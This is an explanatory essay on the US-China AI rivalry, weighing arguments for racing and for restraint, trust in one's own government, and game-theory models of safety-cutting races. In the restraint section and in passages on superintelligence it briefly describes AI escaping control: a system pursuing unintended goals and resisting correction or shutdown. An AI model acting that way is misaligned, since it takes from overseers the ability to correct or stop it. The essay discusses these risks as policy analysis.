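# Rivalry with China, the Pace of AI Development and Trust in One's Own Government

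## The rivalry argument and its parts

The world's most capable AI models come from companies in two rival states, the United States and China. Many Americans see this as a reason to build AI faster, since a country that slows down for safety may be overtaken by an authoritarian power. Others want to slow down because two states racing out of fear of each other may lose control of what they build, or go to war. Both camps make a rivalry argument, meaning that they treat competition with an adversarial state as a reason to change the pace of AI development. Both also rely, often without saying so, on a view of their own government, which would hold much of the power that a lead in AI brings and would have to supervise the companies building AI.

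### Terms, actors and dates

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as capable people, though definitions differ. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, while *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires it to cover every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, explains that the White House now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where others write "AI", so the term in official American statements can simply mean AI.

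A lead is the time by which one country's best models are ahead of another's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) estimates the American lead over China at about six or seven months. A decisive strategic advantage is a much larger lead, one that would let its holder dominate all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt this definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who meant it literally and wrote of "complete world domination".

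Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Export controls are legal limits on selling goods or technology to other countries, and the American ones restrict which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that these controls and a shortage of capital keep Chinese developers short of compute. It contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies plan to spend in a single year. Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese developers had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Pacing is deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that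 safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, popularized the term in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

The White House directs American AI policy and, under President Donald Trump, favours fast development. Congress can write binding rules for AI companies or stop the states from writing their own. Leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax. As Hass (2026) notes in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, Beijing (the leadership of the Chinese state and the Communist Party) steers China's AI industry through state planning, while American AI runs mainly on private investment.

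The dispute took its present shape within about two years. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In January 2025 Trump rescinded President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report on safety, and DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched a technique OpenAI had revealed four months earlier. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, with "global dominance" as its goal. In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, and Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November 2026 the two met again in Shenzhen and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions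 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

### The argument for acceleration

Alvin Graylin criticizes American strategy but accepts that the competition with China is real. His *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the prevailing view in Washington, which is that the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage, and that the only rational course is therefore to go as fast as possible and deny China chips. The argument has four premises.

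1. The rival will keep going if our side slows down.
2. Whoever leads in AI gains a large or lasting advantage.
3. Oversight costs speed.
4. Our side will use the lead better than the rival would.

Therefore our side should not slow down, and should be wary of rules that would slow it.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, relied on the first premise in September 2026 when he said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a Global Times report from Beijing. The premise combines claims about what Chinese developers want and what they are able to do. Their government may not want what Washington fears. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are aiming to put AI to use rather than to reach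 AGI (Chan 2026). ChinaTalk attributes a good part of Chinese developers' progress to following closely behind American ones, through distillation and copying methods that have already worked. If so, slower progress at the American frontier would leave Chinese developers less to copy, and they might slow down even if they tried to keep their pace.

People who accept the second premise can mean very different things by it. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind economically, militarily and scientifically. That would be a serious loss, but of a familiar kind. Others mean that the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lays out their reasoning. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, the leader's systems improve faster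 than anyone else's, so even a small gap widens. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences against nuclear missiles, until it can disarm its rivals without suffering much damage itself. On this view, a lead of a few months could decide the future of the world. Arbel and Tokson answer that knowledge about AI leaks too quickly for any lead to last, and that the competition would not end unless China were conquered or permanently subdued. How much safety a country should give up for a few months' lead depends largely on who is right.

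On the third premise, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, argued in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Almost any rule takes some time to obey, so the dispute is over how much rules slow developers down. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that safety rules would have so small an effect on America's lead that it is unclear whether they would shorten or lengthen it. A rule could lengthen the lead, for instance, by making companies guard their models better against theft.

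The fourth premise compares the two governments. Vice President JD Vance has warned that an America that paused could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. One can share that fear without thinking well of the American government, as long as one thinks it better than China's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish between a case based on national self-interest, which requires only the belief that a dominant rival would endanger one's own country, and a moral case, which requires that the world as a whole be better off under American dominance. A voter in Ohio may find the case from self-interest obvious, but someone in Brazil or India has no such stake in it and would want to hear the moral one.

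Even if all four premises are true, they concern only the danger of going slowly. The conclusion follows only for someone who also judges that hurrying is less dangerous. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, has openly made that judgement about military AI, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system's behavior matches what the people in charge of it intend.

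### The argument for restraint

The argument for restraint starts from the same competition and looks at what each side's speed does to the other.

1. Each side's speed makes the other hurry and cut corners on safety.
2. Cutting corners makes it likelier that people lose control of AI, and the race makes war likelier.
3. If either happens, both sides lose, whoever was ahead.

Therefore each side has a reason of its own to slow down, and to get the other to do the same.

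The first premise is an instance of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. One state acts to protect itself, the other sees a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less secure. Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race can start this cycle by itself, because each new round of investment looks to the other side like proof that a race is under way. Cutting safety work is an obvious way to save time because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, building AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety.

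Humans would lose control of a very capable system if it pursued goals its makers had not intended and could resist their attempts to correct it or switch it off. It would then matter little which country's company had built it. War could come earlier, because a state that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might attack while it still could. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would sharpen the existing dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They also give a reason for caution apart from shared disaster, which is that at most one side can win a race, and it might not be the United States.

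This argument is weakest if the rival would race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they deny that China is such an opponent and hold that American conduct affects what China does. The two arguments therefore conflict on one factual question, whether the rival's pace depends on one's own. Advocates of acceleration treat Chinese progress as largely independent of American conduct, while advocates of restraint treat it as partly a reaction. The ChinaTalk analysis adds a mechanical link that would operate even if nobody in Beijing reacted.

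People who accept that the rivalry is real can still disagree about whether to slow AI development. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that Trump and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead of China. Trump opposes a slowdown because it would put the lead at risk. Amodei wants one, along with tighter chip controls and action against unauthorised distillation so that China does not overtake in the meantime (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Hal Brands of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, takes a position between them. His article *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that a country considering a slowdown must also work seriously to secure matching restraint from China. Chinese commentators in Global Times saw no real disagreement between Trump and Amodei, because they regarded both men's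 positions as ways of containing China.

The deeper split is over whether the builders of superintelligence could control it. Amadori and colleagues compare people who expect the first builder to dominate the world with people who expect superintelligence to escape control and destroy or disempower humanity. Both groups forecast roughly equally fast progress. People who think the builders could keep control have a strong reason to want superintelligence built before China builds it, while those who expect control to fail have strong reason to prevent anyone from building it and little reason to care who would be first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) presents the disagreement as a choice for Washington between a project under American leadership and a shared system of control that includes China.

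### Three kinds of trust

Trust in the adversary means expecting Beijing to keep an agreement, or to do no great harm if it took the lead. Trust in one's own government as a user of AI means expecting it to use powerful systems lawfully and for the public, and not against its critics or to stay in power. Trust in one's own government as an overseer means expecting it to be able and willing to make AI companies act safely.

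A person can hold one of these kinds of trust without the others. A civil-liberties lawyer may want strict federal inspection of AI companies but oppose any police use of their models. An army officer may be confident that the armed forces will use AI within the law, yet think no agency in Washington is competent to inspect a laboratory. Amodei places little trust in the adversary, since he wants to verify any Chinese promise and restrict China's supply of chips. But he asks governments to require that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes principles for legislation, which makes sense only if government can oversee those companies. Johnson has said that AI companies can regulate themselves, so he needs no trust in government as an overseer, though the American lead he wants to protect would put powerful AI within reach of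 the American state.

Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned, and they warn that an American monopoly could empower "internal dictators". They nevertheless favour working with China on safety research. This requires only modest trust in Beijing, because a country that fears losing control of its own AI benefits from knowing how to prevent it. People can also trust a person rather than an institution. Trump said in September 2026 that the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI, according to a New York Times headline that Rendall and colleagues cite. A citizen who agreed would have to reconsider after every election whether to trust the government with AI.

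Each kind of trust supports a different part of the two arguments. The claim that our side will use a lead better depends on trust in the government as a user, and someone who lacks that trust may find an American monopoly nearly as alarming as a Chinese one. Trust in the adversary determines how far an agreement to slow down can go beyond what inspectors can check. Distrust of the government as an overseer can support either argument. A person who thinks regulators are incompetent will expect oversight to slow development for no benefit, which favours acceleration, but will also have one less reason to believe that companies in a hurry will be safe.

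### Which evidence bears on which premise

Chinese policy documents and conduct are the best guide to whether China would keep going if the United States slowed down. Measurements of compute and distillation show how fast it could go. Researchers can use game-theory models to work out when one side's speed would make the other cut corners, given assumptions about what each side wants and knows, and past arms races show whether real states behaved that way. Judging how much the winner would gain mostly requires strategic reasoning about weapons, deterrence and the spread of knowledge. Measurements also help, because a lead that rivals keep closing within months is hard to call lasting. Estimates of how long particular rules or pauses would delay development help in judging the drawbacks of oversight.

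Whether the American government would use a lead well depends on the laws that bind it and on its record, including its conflicts with Anthropic in 2026. The record of officials and companies who invoke China also matters, because a lobbyist may find the argument useful whether or not it is true. Surveys and experiments measure how many people accept each premise and whom they trust. They can show what policy the public would support, but a majority's belief that China will race on regardless is not evidence of what China will do. The hardest premise to test is that a superintelligence built in a hurry would escape control. No one has built such a system, so the evidence consists of arguments, expert forecasts and the misbehaviour of weaker models.

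## Game-theory models of a technology race

One side's speed may make the other cut corners on safety, depending on how close the race is, how much each side minds losing and what they know about each other. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work out when this happens. Solving most models means finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

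In the simplest game, each country either races or holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing this way before arguing against it. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, and if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing then gives each side a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so in this prisoner's dilemma both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. *The Manhattan Trap* instead describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma if the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to below 3, perhaps because a lone racer could still lose control of its AI. The game itself doesn't determine which number is right, so a useful model has to derive the payoffs from something more basic.

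### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model on which much of the later work builds. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

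Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e, for enmity, is how much worse the team finds that outcome than its own safe victory. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that preferred a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

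Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by going slightly below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so losing is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore undercuts only if

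s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

With a gap of 0.3 and maximal enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. At e = 0.3, the leader can choose total safety and there is no risk. In a dead heat, any enmity above zero reduces safety to zero. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each team may cut its precautions a little, see the other do the same, and then cut them further.

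In the formula, a larger lead makes the leader safer, as advocates of acceleration and chip controls would hope, but so does lower enmity, which favours diplomacy. The model measures the capability gap, Δ, in units of what a team gains by dropping all its precautions, so the safety of a six-month lead depends on how much time safety work takes. If dropping all precautions would save developers a year, the lead is a gap of 0.5, and at maximal enmity the chance of disaster is 50%. If it would save them only three months, the same lead is a gap of 2, and the leader has no reason to cut any corners.

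Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to a case with maximal enmity and μ = 2, meaning capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
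| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability strongly affects who wins. Only weak teams take big risks then, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

The effect of knowledge on risk surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that does not know where it stands has little to gain from a gamble, while one that sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to take risks. In their model, ignorance on all sides is never more dangerous than knowledge. But openness about everyone's capabilities can be safer than secrecy when enmity is low and capability matters little.

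### Adding distrust of one's own government

Armstrong and colleagues assume every team has the same level of enmity and mention unequal levels only as a possible refinement. The following illustration builds on their model but is not one of their results.

Let a side value its own safe victory at v and the rival's at r, with disaster still at 0. Dividing by v puts these values on the scale of the original model, so 1 − e equals r/v and

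e = 1 − r/v.

A country that values its own victory at 10 and its rival's at 2 has an enmity of 0.8. If it doubts what its own government would do with the power that winning would bring, it may value its own victory at only 4, which lowers its enmity to 0.5. Someone who thinks the two governments are equally bad has no enmity in this sense, however much they dislike both.

The effect of doubts depends on which country has them. The e in the derivation is the follower's enmity, because the follower decides whether to undercut. With a gap of 0.3, a fall in the follower's enmity from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 62.5% to 40%. The same fall in the leader's enmity changes nothing as long as the leader still prefers its own safe victory to the rival's. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which it wins, and that level depends on the follower's enmity. Distrust at home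 could even increase the danger if it led the leading country to hold back its developers, narrowing the gap.

American models are some months ahead, so Beijing's enmity is what matters here, and Americans' distrust of Washington does not lower it. It would fall if Chinese leaders came to see an American victory as tolerable, for example because they believed a promise not to use the lead against them. It would also fall if they doubted their own system, but v is the value that the people setting the pace place on victory, and rulers seldom doubt that they should hold power.

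### Luck, secrecy and impatience

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, whoever has the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states again choose between safety and performance, but a better score only raises a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. A state that is 0.3 ahead on score wins about 57% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and about 95% of the time if it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

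More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more certain to bring a gain. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while a field is young and nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the goal gets closer. If so, states may be careful early on and become less careful just as the technology becomes powerful.

Luck also changes the effect of information. As in the older model, a highly decisive race between bitter rivals is more dangerous when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. When luck matters more, the opposite is true. In one worked example, the switch occurs at a decisiveness of about 6. A state that can see it is far behind may stop taking risks, while one that only fears it is behind may take needless ones. Whether states should publish or conceal the state of the art therefore depends on how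 predictable progress is, which is hard to judge during a race.

Two extensions of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues bear on the contest between the United States and China. In the first, the loser also gets to test its technology, and both sides invest less in safety because each bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. In the second, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume, by analogy with military casualties, that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. Under that assumption, a democracy is less careful when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

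*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and in each period they can deploy it or wait. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one that it understands better. The main result is that making the technology safer can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. When the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts. Between roughly 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. Below 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have. Research that lowered the risk from just over 20% to just under 17% would therefore make disaster more likely overall,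 because both states would deploy their most powerful version instead of waiting.

Safety research can backfire only until both states are deploying the most powerful version. After that, every further improvement reduces the danger. Greater enmity brings that point sooner, so safety research backfires less readily between bitter rivals than between mild ones. The figures also describe the least dangerous equilibrium, and real states might do worse.

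Stafford and colleagues also find that a lead is not always reassuring. A laggard far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can match its rival without taking large risks. But a laggard with strong enmity and a fairly effective technology will gamble, and it may push the leader to gamble too. Similarly, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also reacted to their opponent's last move. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact to restrain a frustrated laggard, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one line of development in return. When the prize for winning is high, such a pact holds only for some sizes of gap between the two.

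### When holding back pays

Models from 2026 address more directly when a country or company would choose to slow down. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each choose either to race to superintelligence or to pause for maximum safety. A state that pauses may still win later. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for the winner, a figure based on expert surveys. C is the harm from that catastrophe relative to the value of a safe victory.

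Their formulas give two thresholds for C when two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology. If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each does what the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses regardless. So the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma are the same game at different values of C, and the dispute over which one describes the AI race is largely a dispute over how bad losing control would be. The thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if winning brings only 70% of the winner-takes-all advantage.

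An unequal race can go badly even when C is fairly high. Suppose C = 2 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides behaved alike. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and does not want to risk a catastrophe. The laggard races because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". American opponents of a pause fear something similar, but in this model the leader knows the rival will race and chooses to pause anyway.

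Roussel and colleagues think the perceived value of C is rising, citing opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and President Biden's order on AI safety. Trump has since rescinded Biden's order, which shows how easily such a trend can reverse. The model also requires both governments to worry, but most of the polls that Roussel and colleagues cite are American.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race between two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any moment, which is closer to the current debate on pacing. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company develops at a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a company at full speed. There is no danger as long as the most advanced AI stays within what safety research can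 handle. Beyond that point, there is a constant or growing risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits.

The outcome depends on how this risk compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. When the risk is below 0.5, lasting restraint is impossible. Above 1, constant racing by both companies cannot last, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. Between the cutoffs, racing by both and pacing by both are each stable, and each company's choice depends on what it expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9, in which a slightly leading company that slows down against a rival determined to race earns 0.3396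 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. It therefore races, though it would earn even more if both paced.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier. This is compatible with the warning from Stafford and colleagues, who consider a technology that becomes a little safer to use today, so states are more tempted to use it. In the newer model, by contrast, faster safety research means a company gives up less speed by staying within safe limits.

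Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range of risk. If a company's most capable models stay hidden for some time before release, a company that breaks an understanding to pace development can run at full speed for that long before its rival notices, and it keeps the lead. If the delay is too long, pacing collapses. Each side has to be able to see what the other is doing when restraint depends on catching violations. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside them. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing the rival's position can be dangerous, but in their model teams choose only once and have no agreement to keep.

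Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, have also modelled the race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* includes the returns from AI before anyone reaches AGI and states' beliefs about costs and timing. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

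### From the models to the real rivalry

These models are useful for checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In all of them, the conclusion that a country must race because China is its rival depends on further assumptions about the gap between the rivals, the value of winning and the danger of racing. The danger alone doesn't imply that both sides will hold back, since players in several of the models knowingly race despite a risk that both would rather avoid.

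The percentages are not forecasts. They depend on the 2013 model's assumption that a team taking no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.3, that model gave no risk at all. In a variation not in the paper, total carelessness leads to disaster only one time in ten. The follower then always finds it worth gambling, the leader has to drop to a safety level of 0.3 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is 7%. Making the technology less dangerous has raised the risk from the race, much as in the models of Stafford and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh. Players who think the danger is small will race, and nothing in the game corrects them if they are wrong. The models take the probability of losing control as given, although this is what the two camps disagree about most.

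The models also simplify the players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race to AGI, assumes two identical rivals whose safety research advances at the same fixed rate. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat states as single rational agents, while a real ruling party may sacrifice the country's long-term interest to win elections. The models further simplify trust in government as an overseer by assuming that a state gets whatever safety level it picks. In the United States, private companies build the AI, so the country may not get the level Washington chooses, and a rival deciding whether to hold back would have to judge both levels.

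## Strategic arguments for and against racing

The race models take the value of winning and the danger of hurrying as inputs. Strategic writers try to work out both by asking what a lead would let a country do and how its rival would react. Critics of racing mostly accept that a lead is worth having, but dispute how long it could last and how much a country should risk for it.

### The case for staying ahead

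Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage, so he thought the free world's survival depended on building it first. He also thought a lead would make AI safer, because the leader could "cash in" parts of it by devoting extra work to alignment once AI began to improve itself rapidly (quoted in Rendall et al.). Washington could then set the terms of an international safety regime.

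A more modest argument for racing doesn't depend on a superweapon. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch respond to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They describe AI as an "indefinite" race, with no finish line, in which it always matters who is ahead. If China had economically transformative AI first, its economy could pull away from America's, and they point out that the larger economies won the Second World War. Even a brief period of parity might be dangerous, because a Chinese leader who expected China to fall behind again might attack Taiwan while the chance lasted. They therefore want the United States to extend its lead unless safety concerns become overwhelming.

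How far the economic gap would grow depends on how long China went without the technology. If AI raises a country's growth from 4% to 20% a year, and China gets this boost six months after the United States, the American economy gains about 7% on China's in that time. After that, the ratio between them stays the same. With a delay of two years, the gain is about 33%. The gap keeps widening only if growth keeps accelerating or China never gets the technology. The argument about Taiwan has a further weakness. The same now-or-never pressure would arise if American AI were about to pull far ahead, so a growing lead might provoke the attack it was supposed to deter.

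Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the first, Washington has stopped chip smuggling, closed off Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, most of the world uses American AI, and Washington has more leverage over Beijing on safety. In the second, Washington has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing deploys them faster in its economy and armed forces, and Chinese companies win customers abroad with cheaper systems.

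Anthropic fears a Chinese lead in AI chiefly because dictatorships have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that need. It also argues that a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. It gives no calculation for the figure of 12 to 24 months. Critics of racing worry most that an American company will lose control of its AI or that China will use force to stop the United States from pulling ahead, and neither scenario includes either outcome.

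### How long a lead could last

Arbel and Tokson argue that a country that speeds up its AI development also speeds up its rival's, because knowledge about AI leaks. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. They also expect little lasting commercial advantage, because customers switch easily between models. They acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories, capital and know-how that is hard to write down, while AI methods spread through papers, products and people who change jobs.

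Anthropic bases its case on the advantage in chips. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, so a lead in chips should produce a lead in models. Distillation and smuggling weaken this advantage, but Anthropic thinks governments can stop them. Future evidence could settle much of this disagreement. If governments did stop both and Chinese models still stayed within a few months of American ones, Anthropic's theory would be hard to defend.

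Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines the case for giving up safety rules in order to win. He finds that it needs three assumptions:

1. A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules cost a lot of speed.
3. Getting there first adds more to a country's security than hasty deployment takes away.

He cites comparisons from Stanford University's AI Index as evidence against a lasting American lead. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and nearly twelve times as much private investment.

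These figures show that America's advantage in money and chips did not keep Chinese models far behind on those tests. But scores also converge when both models near the maximum score, and a small difference in score can hide a lead of months. ChinaTalk's much later estimate still put the American lead at six or seven months. That is too short for a plan to win first and regulate afterwards, unless something decisive can happen in that time.

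### Whether a lead could be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a large lead in AI might let a country dominate a rival even if a small lead would not. In their illustration, progress comes in numbered levels, and a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would then need a very large gap, which rivals have several ways to prevent. They can copy the leader's advances, since catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward. They can also steal the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the top level means keeping out a determined and well-resourced state. If copying and theft fail, rivals can attack data centres.

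People who expect a decisive advantage reply that self-improving AI could open a large gap before anyone had time to copy or steal the technology. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because each tenfold increase in compute brings only roughly the same improvement as the last, and self-improving AI would still need chips, factories and electricity. Unless its progress was exponential, they expect rivals to catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very rapid self-improvement would make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI, and with it any advantage.

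The leader would also have to overcome its rival's nuclear weapons, either by finding submarines and mobile launchers or by shooting down nearly every missile they fired. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who cite him, are less sure, and compare people speculating about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Although researchers can already measure how much AI speeds up AI research, they cannot measure whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, so a government would have to decide whether to race without knowing this.

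### What safety rules cost

Someone who expects only a short lead may still want to keep it, and needs to know how much safety rules would shorten it. Abiri argues that well-designed rules slow development only slightly and sometimes speed it up. A British scheme that let financial companies test new products under supervision cut the average time to authorization by 40%. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. IBM reported that adopting standards for recording the origin of data cut the time needed to clear data for its AI by about 60%.

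Most of this evidence comes from other industries. The drug and finance figures compare efficient regulation with slower regulation, so they don't show that regulated companies move as fast as unregulated ones. A review lasting 9.9 months would be longer than the whole estimated American lead. Baidu, one of Abiri's Chinese examples, also counts against him, because it had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators carried out a mandatory security assessment.

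A delayed release need not delay research, however, because a company can keep developing a model while regulators examine it. Abiri also reports that most leading Chinese models got through the process within weeks once developers had standardized their documents. The time lost therefore depends on the rule, including whether it applies to training a model or releasing it. Researchers could measure this in weeks for each proposal, but they can't settle how many weeks of lead a given reduction in risk is worth, because that also depends on how much people fear each outcome.

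### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to slow down for safety is attractive because it seems to offer both safety and victory. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, too, a leader that is further ahead can take more care. But a country that uses months of its lead for safety can't also count them towards a decisive advantage. If it is 12 months ahead and stops for nine months to work on alignment while its rival carries on, it will be three months ahead when it starts again.

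The leader also has to be able to hold back AI that safety research has not caught up with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this ability "capability restraint", a term they borrow from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Finding out that a model is dangerous does little good if the developer cannot act on the result, and racing makes every delay harder to accept. Racing also leaves less time for research. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

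Advocates of speed reply that researchers may only learn to align powerful AI by working with it, and that better models will do much of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that this may hold for technical work. But reducing much of the danger also requires new laws, agreements between governments and changes in institutions, which don't come faster just because models improve faster. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead over China to improve safety.

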